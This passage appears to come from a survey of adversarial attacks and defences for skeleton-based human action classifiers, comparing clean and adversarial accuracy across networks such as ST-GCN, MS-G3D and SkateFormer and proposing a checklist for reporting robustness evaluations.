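The TASAR results with full access cannot be used to rank the networks, because nearly every success rate is close to 100%. The transfer results vary enough to rank them, but their tables omit the targets' clean accuracies. Cao and colleagues measured clean accuracy for four of the same architectures, which gives a rough guide. The table pairs those accuracies with TASAR's success rates when the surrogate was STTFormer, a transformer, so all four networks were tested on motions made for a different network.

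| Target | Clean accuracy, NTU 60 | TASAR success, NTU 60 | Clean accuracy, NTU 120 | TASAR success, NTU 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 87.8% | 26.44% | 82.1% | 34.61% |
| MS-G3D | 89.6% | 42.78% | 84.0% | 46.63% |
| CTR-GCN | 89.6% | 16.35% | 84.0% | 19.71% |
| SkateFormer | 92.6% | 18.38% | 86.6% | 26.92% |

SkateFormer is the most accurate model on both datasets but not the hardest to fool on either. MS-G3D and CTR-GCN have equal clean accuracies, yet the attack succeeds more than twice as often on MS-G3D as on CTR-GCN. The choice of surrogate also matters. With ST-GCN as the surrogate, SkateFormer was the hardest to fool of the five other targets on NTU 60, at 17.22%, and the easiest on NTU 120, at 25.24%.

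The accuracies and success rates in this table come from separately trained networks, and networks with the same architecture can perform quite differently. In one of Diao and colleagues' tests on NTU 120, an ST-GCN with TASAR's added component had a clean accuracy of about 64%, compared with 82.1% for the ST-GCN that Cao and colleagues used.

*Bones of Contention* offers a better test, because it measures clean accuracy and attack success on the same networks. These are its results for ISAAC-K on three-dimensional motions, with the number of queries averaged over successful attacks only.

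| Network | NTU 60: clean accuracy | Success | Queries | NTU 120: clean accuracy | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 87.8% | 100% | 20 | 82.1% | 100% | 23 |
| MS-AAGCN | 89.0% | 99% | 30 | 82.8% | 97% | 31 |
| ST-GCN++ | 89.3% | 100% | 35 | 83.2% | 98% | 30 |
| CTR-GCN | 89.6% | 99% | 27 | 84.0% | 98% | 34 |
| MS-G3D | 89.6% | 99% | 27 | 84.0% | 98% | 35 |
| DG-STGCN | 91.2% | 99% | 38 | 85.7% | 100% | 43 |
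| Hyperformer | 90.8% | 89% | 28 | 70.2% | 88% | 22 |
| SkateFormer | 92.6% | 88% | 75 | 86.6% | 83% | 48 |

SkateFormer is the most accurate network in the table and the hardest to fool. If the attack success rates count only motions that it first labelled correctly, its adversarial accuracy is 11% on NTU 60 and 15% on NTU 120. But Hyperformer is the least accurate network on NTU 120, by almost 12 points, and is still the second hardest to fool. These two are the only transformers, so architecture is a more likely explanation for their robustness than accuracy.

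Among the six graph networks, the more accurate ones tend to take more queries to fool. On NTU 120, the number of queries rises almost in step with accuracy, from 23 queries for ST-GCN to 43 for DG-STGCN. But the attack eventually fooled both networks on every motion, so the additional accuracy delayed it without producing any measurable adversarial accuracy. On NW-UCLA, LA-GCN was the most accurate of four networks, at 95.7%, and failed on every motion, while the two least accurate, both at 93.8%, each failed on 91%.

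Transfer results are weaker evidence about robustness than either of these measures, because they also depend on how much the surrogate resembles the target. Wang, He and colleagues found that motions made for 2s-AGCN fooled MS-G3D only 3% of the time, so by this measure MS-G3D would be by far the most robust of their targets. But in the TASAR benchmark it was among the easiest to fool, with success rates of 43% to 67% on NTU 60. Motions made for DGNN rarely fooled AS-GCN, and vice versa, with success rates of 7% and 11%, although SMART with full access fooled each model on more than 90% of motions.

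## Clean and adversarial accuracy of defended skeleton classifiers

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy about as much in skeleton classifiers as in image classifiers when the attacker may move every joint in every frame. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2023), in *Fourier Analysis on Robustness of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained two graph networks, ST-GCN and the newer TCA-GCN, on NTU 60 with and without adversarial training. The input was the joint positions, the bones (the vector from one joint to the next), or the frame-to-frame change in one of these.

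They tested the networks with ten-step PGD and an ℓ2 budget of three times the person's head length, the same budget as in training. The budget covers the whole clip, so if the head is 20 cm long and the clip has 4,500 coordinates, an attacker who spreads it evenly can move each coordinate by 0.9 cm. The last two columns below count only motions that both versions of the network labelled correctly before the attack.

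| Network and input | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Clean-accuracy cost | Under PGD, undefended | Under PGD, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN, joints | 85.3% | 79.8% | 5.5 | 6.00% | 61.2% |
| ST-GCN, joint motion | 84.8% | 73.1% | 11.7 | 0.61% | 48.3% |
| ST-GCN, bones | 85.4% | 79.7% | 5.7 | 0.35% | 52.5% |
| ST-GCN, bone motion | 84.4% | 76.0% | 8.4 | 0.02% | 40.5% |
| TCA-GCN, joints | 89.4% | 82.1% | 7.3 | 1.72% | 64.6% |
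| TCA-GCN, joint motion | 86.7% | 77.2% | 9.5 | 0.04% | 51.6% |
| TCA-GCN, bones | 89.2% | 82.2% | 7.0 | 0.21% | 60.8% |
| TCA-GCN, bone motion | 86.3% | 78.4% | 7.9 | 0.03% | 46.5% |

The defended skeleton classifiers lose an average of 7.9 points of clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 ResNet of Mądry and colleagues happened to lose the same amount, although the two perturbation budgets are not comparable.

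The figures under PGD leave out motions that either version got wrong, so they are higher than adversarial accuracy over the whole test set would be. For the defended ST-GCN with joint positions, 61.2% corresponds to 40% to 55% accuracy on all test motions under this attack, depending on how many motions both versions labelled correctly. The attack is also short, at ten steps, so the true adversarial accuracy may be lower.

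### Which changes the defended networks resist

Tanaka and colleagues then examined what kinds of change the networks had learned to resist. They split each change to a motion into waves with a temporal and a spatial frequency. Temporal frequency measures how quickly the change varies from frame to frame, and spatial frequency measures how much it differs between connected joints. The transform is

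UᵀXW,

where X holds one coordinate of every joint in every frame and W is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform over time. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of D − A, where A records which joints are connected and D records how many connections each joint has. A steady sideways shift of the whole body has the lowest frequency in both senses. Shaking the whole body left and right in alternate frames has the lowest spatial frequency but the highest temporal frequency.

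Undefended networks were most sensitive to changes that vary slowly over time, whatever their spatial frequency. Adversarial training made them less sensitive, especially to changes with high spatial and temporal frequencies. Attacks that still fooled the defended networks mostly used low frequencies, except when the input was bone motion.

Earlier work found that adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to high-frequency corruptions such as random noise but less resistant to low-frequency ones such as fog. By contrast, the defended skeleton networks usually resisted low-frequency noise at least as well as the undefended ones, and Tanaka and colleagues conclude that skeleton networks avoid this trade-off. However, they tested noise resistance only on motions that both the defended and undefended networks had labelled correctly, so the result does not affect the loss of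 clean accuracy in the table.

The defended networks were also much more accurate under random noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to the joint positions, ST-GCN's accuracy was 42.5% without adversarial training and 98.8% with it, again on motions that both versions had labelled correctly. But when Tanaka and colleagues hid one of five body parts by setting its coordinates to zero, the undefended network was more accurate in 30 of the 40 comparisons. With both hands hidden, ST-GCN's accuracy was 80.5% without adversarial training and 48.5% with it. The frequencies do not explain this result, and Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the cause is the loss of information needed to recognise the action.

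### Training on altered bone lengths

The same three researchers had earlier reported that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy. Tanaka and colleagues trained two networks on HDM05 against their bone-length attack, which only rescales bones. They separately measured the effect of training on randomly rotated skeletons.

| Training on HDM05 | ST-GCN, clean accuracy | SGN, clean accuracy |
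|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without rotation | 86.1% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary, with rotation | 89.8% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial, on bone lengths | 89.8% | 95.5% |

Adversarial training raised ST-GCN's clean accuracy by 3.7 points and made it about as hard to fool with altered bone lengths as SGN was without such training. SGN also became more robust, but its clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points from Tanaka and colleagues' reference figure of 96.1%. The sampling error is one to two points, so this drop could easily be chance. Only the ST-GCN result therefore supports the claim that this training improves clean accuracy.

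Tanaka and colleagues attribute the gain to the small number of dimensions, which is 30 on HDM05. They suggest that with so few dimensions, adversarial examples resemble the varied copies of training data used in data augmentation. The number of dimensions could matter because random variation comes much closer to the worst case when the attacker controls few numbers. For example, in a linear score with equal weights, a random change to n numbers typically shifts the score by 1/√n of the largest possible shift, which is 18% for 30 bone lengths but only 1.5% for 4,500 joint coordinates.

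The rotation results give the explanation some support. Rotation raised ST-GCN's clean accuracy by the same 3.7 points and also lowered the bone-length attack's success rate, by about 20 points at one budget. But rotating a skeleton doesn't change its bone lengths, so the rotated motions don't directly resemble the adversarial ones. Training with randomly chosen bone lengths would be a better test. Because HDM05 has only five performers, varying the bones may help simply by showing the network more body shapes.

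The result is a counterexample to the claim that adversarial training always lowers clean accuracy, but it does not rule out a trade-off under larger threat models. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies when an attacker can reverse many weak but useful features. A bone-length attacker cannot change joint angles or timing, so the network can keep using any feature that depends on them. An attacker who can move every joint in every frame can alter those features too, and against that attacker ST-GCN lost at least 5.5 points on NTU 60. The two experiments also use different datasets and budgets, so they do not isolate the effect of dimension.

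### BEAT and its vanishing gradients

Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*, introduced BEAT (Bayesian Energy-based Adversarial Training), which leaves a trained classifier unchanged and adds small networks that correct its scores. "Black-box" here means the defender does not need to know how the classifier works inside.

BEAT's training assigns a probability to each combination of an original motion x, an altered motion x̃ and a label y:

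p(x, x̃, y) ∝ exp[g(x)_y + g(x̃)_y − λd(x, x̃)].

Here g(x)_y is the classifier's score for label y, and d measures differences in bone length, position, velocity and acceleration. The model is "energy-based" because it gives likely combinations low energy, which is the negative of the expression in brackets. Training draws altered motions that are likely under the model, so they tend to move much like the originals, and the added networks learn to label both versions correctly. BEAT is Bayesian because it samples several sets of weights for the added network (Wang, Diao and colleagues use five) and averages their predictions.

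The BEAT experiments covered four networks and three datasets. The table shows the results for MS-G3D on NTU 60. The SMART and CIASA attacks both need full access to the classifier. SMART ran for 1,000 steps and CIASA for 100. The accuracies in the last two columns are converted from attack success rates on correctly labelled motions. MART and TRADES are forms of adversarial training developed for images.

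| Training of MS-G3D | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under SMART | Accuracy under CIASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.36% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, with SMART | 87.79% | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Randomized smoothing | 88.12% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| MART | 85.35% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
| TRADES | 85.16% | 0.0% | 43.8% |
| BEAT | 88.78% | 60.1% | 58.4% |

The tables support the claim about clean accuracy. Over the 12 combinations of network and dataset, BEAT lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points on average and by 0.94 at most. TRADES lowers it by 3.8 points on average. BEAT's robustness varies more across networks, with accuracy under the SMART attack on NTU 60 of 51.6% for SGN, 28.3% for ST-GCN and 22.2% for CTR-GCN.

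The comparison with TRADES is less fair than it looks, because Wang, Diao and colleagues trained TRADES with a budget of 0.005 and 20-step attacks, then tested it with 1,000 steps of SMART, which has no fixed budget. The zeros show that the attack eventually succeeds, but it may have needed a larger budget than TRADES was trained for. Training TRADES with larger budgets improved its resistance and lowered its clean accuracy, as it does for images.

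A more serious doubt is whether BEAT's shrinking gradients reflect real robustness. On SGN, SMART's success rate fell from 96.39% with one added network to 57.13% with three, 40.10% with five and 27.40% with seven, while the average gradient moved towards zero. Wang, Diao and colleagues cite a theoretical result that such vanishing gradients make very wide Bayesian networks robust. But vanishing gradients can also just keep an attack from finding harmful changes that still exist, as in the image defence whose scores Croce and Hein rescaled.

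Wang, Diao and colleagues tested for gradient masking with an adaptive attack, EOT-SMART, which averages the gradients at several randomly interpolated motions. It raised the attack success rate by at most 3.5 points. Averaging helps when gradients are noisy, but if they are all close to zero, their average is too. The test therefore does not rule out masking by near-zero gradients, which is the kind BEAT is most likely to have.

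BEAT was also tested against BASAR, an attack that needs no gradients. The size of the change BASAR needs to fool a classifier measures the classifier's robustness. On HDM05, BEAT cut SMART's success against SGN from 97.99% to 26.82%, but the average joint displacement BASAR needed rose only from 0.84 to 1.05. For MS-G3D on NTU 60, the displacement stayed at 0.09. If BEAT had moved the decision boundary far from most motions, BASAR should have needed much larger changes.

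BEAT's design also suggests a stronger attack. The added networks receive only the original classifier's scores, so the defended classifier's output depends on those scores alone. If an attacker alters a kick until the original classifier gives it exactly the scores of an ordinary jump, the defended classifier must give it the same output as that jump. The attacker can use the original classifier's gradients, which BEAT leaves intact, to search for this change. The published tests attack the defended model as a whole and omit transfer attacks, which Wang, Diao and colleagues consider unreliable for skeletons. Matching the scores might take a larger change than switching the predicted class, so it is unclear how far BEAT's accuracy would fall.

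### Mixing natural and unnatural motions

Many of the same researchers also proposed mixed-manifold adversarial training, or MMAT. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, call a motion "on-manifold" if every pose respects the body's bone lengths and joint limits. MMAT trains on original motions, natural altered motions and unnatural altered motions together, with the loss

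μ_c L_c + μ_on L_on + μ_off L_off,

where the three weights add up to 1. They expected the natural alterations to improve clean accuracy, because these resemble real motions missing from the training set, and the unnatural ones to improve robustness. The main version generates both kinds with SMART, with and without its penalty for unnatural movement.

The results for HDM05 use 200 steps of each attack:

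| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under SMART | Accuracy under CIASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | Ordinary | 87.2% | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| ST-GCN | TRADES | 85.8% | 65.83% | 63.54% |
| ST-GCN | MMAT | 91.0% | 62.33% | 60.91% |
| MS-G3D | Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.47% | 4.19% |
| MS-G3D | TRADES | 90.0% | 84.33% | 82.90% |
| MS-G3D | MMAT | 93.8% | 84.79% | 85.06% |
| SGN | Ordinary | 94.1% | 22.56% | 22.56% |
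| SGN | TRADES | 91.2% | 36.53% | 25.08% |
| SGN | MMAT | 93.9% | 48.44% | 45.15% |
| FR-HEAD | Ordinary | 93.4% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| FR-HEAD | TRADES | 93.0% | 76.3% | 75.4% |
| FR-HEAD | MMAT | 93.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |

MMAT lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points on three networks and raises it by 3.8 points on ST-GCN. That gain probably reflects a weak reference model. Randomized smoothing raised ST-GCN's clean accuracy by 3.2 points, and rotation and bone-length training each raised it by 3.7 in separate experiments by Tanaka and colleagues. An undefended ST-GCN reached 93.22% on HDM05 in the BEAT experiments, higher than any of these improved versions, although the data were prepared differently. Almost any extra variety in the training data seems to help a poorly trained ST-GCN on this small dataset.

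Changing the weights still trades some clean accuracy for adversarial accuracy. For MS-G3D, training on original and natural altered motions gave 95.1% clean accuracy and 79.75% under SMART. Replacing the original motions with unnatural altered ones gave 93.8% and 84.79%, the figures in the table. Diao, Wang and colleagues chose different weights for each network but describe only a training set and a test set. If they used test results to choose the weights, the figures for MMAT are somewhat too favourable.

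A second version, which generates its training motions with BASAR, has even higher clean accuracy, at 91.2% for ST-GCN and 95.9% for MS-G3D. Its published results under attack cannot all be accuracies, because the figure for ST-GCN under SMART rises from 47.54% after 50 steps to 92.63% after 200, which is above the network's clean accuracy. The results would make sense as attack success rates, in which case this version has little robustness left after 200 steps and its higher clean accuracy is not evidence against a trade-off.

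The evidence for the main version's robustness is stronger than the evidence for BEAT's. BASAR needed an average displacement of 0.10 to fool the ordinary ST-GCN and 5.98 to fool the one trained with MMAT. For MS-G3D the displacement rose from 0.70 to 10.30, and for SGN from 7.93 to 13.06. The searches against BEAT required natural motions and these did not, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the sixtyfold increase for ST-GCN.

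EOT-SMART lowered MMAT's accuracy below its level under ordinary SMART by 0.4 points on ST-GCN, 0.9 on MS-G3D and 2.0 on SGN. The published EOT-SMART accuracy for ST-GCN, 46.41%, repeats SGN's by mistake, since subtracting 0.4 points from ST-GCN's 62.33% under ordinary SMART gives about 61.9%. More attack steps may matter more than EOT's averaging, since ST-GCN's accuracy under ordinary SMART fell from 85.68% after 50 steps to 62.33% after 200, and may still have been falling.

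### Rounding the coordinates

*QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a defence that also interferes with gradients, this time deliberately. It protects self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled motions by comparing varied versions of them. Chen and colleagues report that TRADES and BEAT gave these networks only limited protection. QCLR rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1, and later replaces some internal features with the closest entry from a learned list. Chen and colleagues report that QCLR is more robust than existing defences, with clean accuracy close to that of the original networks.

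Chen and colleagues say that the rounding absorbs small changes and "breaks the gradient propagation". Athalye and colleagues called the second effect shattered gradients. To train the network, Chen and colleagues have to estimate gradients through the rounding. An attacker can use the same kind of estimate, and a convincing test of QCLR needs an attack that uses one.

Rounding does not absorb every small change. If coordinates are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of 0.01 can push about 20% of them across a threshold. Each of those moves by 0.1 after rounding, ten times as far as the attacker moved it.

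### Comparing results across papers

Robustness figures for the same skeleton defence differ widely between papers. For ST-GCN trained with TRADES on HDM05, the MMAT paper reports 65.83% accuracy under 200 steps of SMART. The BEAT paper reports an attack success rate for the same combination that converts to 18.8% accuracy under 1,000 steps. For MS-G3D, the two accuracies are 84.33% and 39.8%. The papers share several authors, but their data preparation and trained networks differ, so the number of steps may explain only part of the gap.

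RobustBench's uniform tests avoid much of this problem for images. TASAR's benchmark brings some of that consistency to skeleton classifiers, but it focuses on transfer attacks, which are usually a weaker test of a defence.

Certified accuracy would not depend on the attack. Randomized smoothing can provide it, but the BEAT and MMAT comparisons include smoothing only as another defence to attack and list no certified accuracy for it. A certificate would also cover only small movements. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm, a level at which the adversarially trained ST-GCN was still accurate if the coordinates are in metres. With 100,000 samples, the largest possible ℓ2 radius is 3.8 times the standard deviation, or 19 cm for the whole clip. Each coordinate could move by less than 3 mm if this were spread evenly over 4,500 coordinates. The radius is also less than a third of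 the 60 cm budget in the PGD tests, again assuming a head length of 20 cm.

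## What a robustness report should contain

Published robustness figures are hard to compare because papers leave out different details. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew up a checklist for evaluations, after most papers that proposed defences were found to have tested them incorrectly or incompletely. They divide common mistakes into severe flaws that can invalidate every claim in an evaluation, pitfalls that can hide a weak defence, and problems that affect only some kinds of defence. They included each check because it would have revealed the mistake in several failed evaluations they knew of.

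They also warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not pass them all.

Most of the checklist is about whether the attacks were strong enough. It has no items for an undefended reference model, extra training data, sampling error or repeated training runs, all of which have affected comparisons between defences. The format below adds them.

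| Item | Error it prevents | In the 2019 checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, with units | Comparing accuracies against different attackers | Yes |
| Clean accuracy of the robust model | Overlooking a defence that ruins ordinary performance | Yes |
| Clean accuracy of a matched undefended model | Mistaking a better network or more data for a cheap defence | No |
| Robustness curve | Reporting only the budget that favours one method | Yes |
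| Attacks, settings, software and adaptive tests | Mistaking a failed search for robustness | Yes |
| Certified accuracy, where available | Treating an upper bound as the true value | Yes, for some defences |
| Extra data and compute | Crediting a method with gains that came from resources | No |
| Sample size, intervals and paired comparisons | Treating chance differences as progress | No |
| Repeated training runs and results by class | Taking one lucky run for a better method, or an average for every class | No |
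| Code and the trained network | Making independent tests slow or impossible | Yes |

The last item saves a lot of work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them.

### Threat model and clean accuracy

Without a threat model, nobody can refute a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack that uses ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the claim, because such a change to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 5.5, which is well above the 1.5 limit.

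The threat model should also list anything the defender keeps secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every network output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

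Some defences refuse to label suspicious inputs. A single clean accuracy is not enough to judge them, because a system that refuses every input never mislabels anything. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the system refuses more inputs.

The matched undefended model should have the same architecture and training data as the robust one, including any synthetic images. Bunzel argues that every robustness paper should report how the two compare, because a clean accuracy of 84% could reflect a loss of two points or ten. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that one step of their adversarial training takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes through the network, while an ordinary training step takes as much as three. Training an undefended copy of their best network on the same number of images would therefore have added only about 11%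 to the computation.

### Attacks and their settings

For each attack, a report should give the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the loss and the software library. The attack's name alone is not enough, because Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack can be nearly optimal in one library and weak in another.

Doubling the number of steps is a simple test of whether an attack has run long enough. If accuracy falls again, the attack has not finished. The ST-GCN trained with MMAT on HDM05 would probably have failed this test, since its accuracy under SMART fell sharply between 50 and 200 steps. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence took a million. They also recommend at least ten random starting points.

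Another check is to remove the part of the defence that is supposed to provide robustness and attack what remains. For example, a defence might combine rounding with robust training. If the attack also fails on a normally trained network with the same rounding, the rounding is probably blocking the attack's gradients, and the attack's failure on the full defence is not evidence that the training works.

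A long table of attacks can make an evaluation look more thorough than it is. The basic iterative method, for example, is almost the same as PGD without the random start, so listing it alongside PGD adds little evidence. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few different attacks, each adapted to the defence, including one that uses no gradients and one that uses only the predicted label.

Stating that a defence was tested with adaptive attacks is not enough, because all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already undergone some form of adaptive testing. Tramèr and colleagues describe their initial hypotheses about each defence's weaknesses, then their experiments in the order they ran them. A defence paper could do the same and include the failed attempts, so that readers can see which weaknesses the researchers looked for.

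Testing at many budgets takes computation, but researchers can rule out a weak defence early. Scionis and colleagues compare a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries per image with an established model's curve after 12,000. If the candidate's curve is already lower at every budget, further queries cannot raise it. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, so a new kind of attack could still reverse the order.

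The report should give certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack if a certificate exists. Without one, the proven lower bound on robust accuracy is zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof covers only the inputs tested, so certified accuracy on a test set has sampling error like any other accuracy.

### Extra data and compute

A yes-or-no entry for extra data can mislead. RobustBench marks the rank 1 network as trained without extra data, although a note beside it mentions 300 million synthetic images. It marks the rank 2 entry, the same network with MeanSparse added, as trained with extra data. A reader who filtered the table by this column would keep only one of the two.

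Describing the data in words is more useful. Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million different images with three generators and showed the network 500 million in total, repeating some. They mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. The network has 366 million parameters, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The report should also state which images the researchers used to choose their settings. Bartoldson and colleagues chose learning rates and batch sizes partly by accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 test set. The resulting bias is probably small because the set has 10,000 images and there were few settings to choose from, but a separate validation set would have avoided it.

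### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample of the images a classifier might receive. If a network labels a share a of n test images correctly, an approximate 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n).

A robust accuracy of 73.71% measured on 10,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.86 points. On 1,000 images, the interval would be ±2.7 points. The top CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy of 93.68% has a narrower interval, ±0.48 points, because accuracies near 0% or 100% vary less between samples.

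The robustness gap of 19.97 points is also a share of the test images, so the same formula applies and gives ±0.78 points. Treating clean and adversarial accuracy as if they came from separate samples would give ±0.99, which is too wide.

Comparisons between two models on the same images also need a paired calculation. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. Let b be the number that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. Then

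difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The top two entries on RobustBench differ by 0.61 points, or 61 images. Both were tested on the same images, so the uncertainty in that difference depends on how many images only one of them classifies correctly. If there are 201 such images, split 131 to 70, the interval for the difference is ±0.28 points and the lead is clear. With 2,001, split 1,031 to 970, the interval is ±0.88 points and the lead could be chance. Treating the accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give ±1.2 points in both cases, which would hide the clear lead in the first. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone, so researchers should publish the result for each image.

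These intervals do not account for adversarial examples that the attacks failed to find. The adaptive attack on the rank 2 model lowered its accuracy by 2.18 points, more than twice the sampling margin of ±0.85.

### Training runs and classes

Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its starting weights and the order of its training images, so its accuracy changes slightly. Claims about a training method therefore need repeated runs. Suppose five runs give adversarial accuracies of 50.1%, 50.3%, 50.6%, 50.6% and 50.9%. The mean is 50.5%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points, so a single result of 50.8% from a rival method would not show that it is better. A claim about one released network needs no repeated runs, because users will get that exact network.

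An average can also hide a weak class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. A network could have 76.3% adversarial accuracy on nine classes and 50% on the tenth and still average 73.7%. If the tenth class is the one an attacker wants to disguise, the average overstates the network's robustness to that attack. Results for single classes are less precise, with intervals of about ±3 points, and the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will tend to be below that class's true accuracy.

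### The format applied to two classifiers

The table applies the format to the top CIFAR-10 model and to the MS-G3D skeleton classifier that Diao, Wang and colleagues trained with MMAT on HDM05.

| Item | WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | MS-G3D with MMAT, HDM05 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full access, any wrong label, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Full access, penalty for unnatural motion, no fixed budget |
| Clean accuracy | 93.68% ± 0.48 | 93.8% |
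| Matched undefended model | Not published | 94.4% |
| Accuracy under attack | 73.71% ± 0.86 | 84.79% under SMART, 85.06% under CIASA |
| Robustness curve | Not published | Not published |
| Attack settings | AutoAttack | 200 steps of each attack |
| Adaptive test | None recorded | EOT-SMART, about 83.9% |
| Certified accuracy | Not published | Not published |
| Extra data | 300 million synthetic images | Altered versions of the training motions |
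| Training compute | More than 10²¹ operations | Not given with the results |
| Repeated runs | Not published | Not given with the results |
| Results by class | Not published | Not given with the results |
| Human judgements | 727 altered images judged invalid | Available for SMART against other networks |

Without an undefended model for comparison, the CIFAR-10 network's loss of clean accuracy is uncertain by several percentage points. The missing curve would be easier to supply, because anyone with the trained network could run a minimum-norm attack on it. Scionis and colleagues did not include the network among their 20 CIFAR-10 models.

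The last row also needs care. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of three people and GPT-4 labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. But the researchers checked only images that had fooled the network, so excluding the invalid ones could only raise its score. Any unrecognisable image that the network happened to label correctly still counted as correct. A fair correction would have people check a random sample of all the altered images.

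The skeleton results include an undefended model for comparison but are less precise. If the test set were a tenth of HDM05, the confidence interval for 84.79% would be ±4.6 points, and the 0.6-point drop in clean accuracy would be a difference of only one or two motions.

A skeleton report needs further items, since a norm is a poor guide to whether people will notice a change:

- the largest change in bone length, as a percentage
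- limits on joint angles, speed and acceleration, with speed treated as a vector so that sideways shaking counts
- joint displacements in centimetres or as a share of body height
- the share of altered motions that break any of these limits, which should not count as successful attacks
- human judgements of whether the motion looks natural and still shows the original action.

SMART penalizes unnatural motion but sets no hard limits, so most of these entries would be averages at best. The people judging naturalness should see motions that fooled the defended network. Participants in SMART's study judged motions that fooled undefended networks, and fooling a defended one may take larger or stranger changes. The judges should also see pairs of identical motions, to measure how often they report a difference that isn't there.

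### One summary score or several numbers

The best argument for a single score is that people have to choose a classifier, and a report with a dozen numbers lets researchers emphasise the flattering ones. A score fixed in advance prevents this. For instance, the Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues ranks defences under one norm without anyone choosing a budget.

The argument for reporting several numbers is that any single score depends on a judgement about which errors matter. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise users to check where on the curve a defence is strong. Bunzel keeps the loss of clean accuracy separate from adversarial accuracy because he considers the trade-off inherently two-dimensional.

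A simple model of deployment shows how much depends on the judgement. Suppose that an attacker alters a share q of all inputs and succeeds whenever AutoAttack would. The classifier's overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · adversarial accuracy.

By this measure, the undefended model on RobustBench is better than the top robust model if q, the share of inputs that attackers alter, is below 1.5%, and MixedNUTS is better than it if q is below 27%. Some papers rank defences by the plain average of clean and adversarial accuracy, which assumes that attackers alter half of all inputs.

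The choice of model also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the undefended model is preferable to the top robust model only when q is below about 0.15%. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm.

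It is therefore better for a published report to give several numbers, including clean and adversarial accuracy, than a single score. A reader who knows q and the costs can calculate a suitable score from these numbers, but can't recover the two accuracies from a score alone. Leaderboards still need a rule for ranking entries, and their maintainers can publish it beside the separate figures.

### Worst-case accuracy or measures closer to real use

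Gilmer et al. (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers are limited to tiny changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. An attacker who can choose the input can also look for one that the classifier already gets wrong, and robustness to ℓp changes doesn't protect against that.

Where there is no attacker, the worst case may also be the wrong target. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose that a classifier should withstand most changes within a budget rather than all of them. For an input x, probabilistic robustness can be measured as

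P[f(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn at random from the allowed changes.

Random sampling can estimate a classifier's error rate under random changes to an image, with a known margin of error and without designing an attack. If 10,000 random changes to an image cause no errors, the chance that another random change will cause one is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Tests with common corruptions such as fog and blur serve a similar purpose, since they imitate changes that cameras and weather produce.

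One reason to report worst-case accuracy is that random tests can miss failures an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker may find it by following a gradient. The linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights is an extreme case. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reverse its decision on an input, while a random change would have to be about 34 standard deviations from the average to do so. Its probabilistic robustness on that input is therefore practically 100%, even though its worst-case robustness is zero.

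The skeleton results cast doubt on the other main argument for ℓp tests, that a classifier that fails them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. On NTU 60, undefended ST-GCNs almost always failed when an attacker could move every joint, but rarely when the attacker could only change bone lengths, by up to 10%. Failure under an ℓp attack shows that harmful changes exist, but whether a real attacker can make them depends on what that attacker controls.

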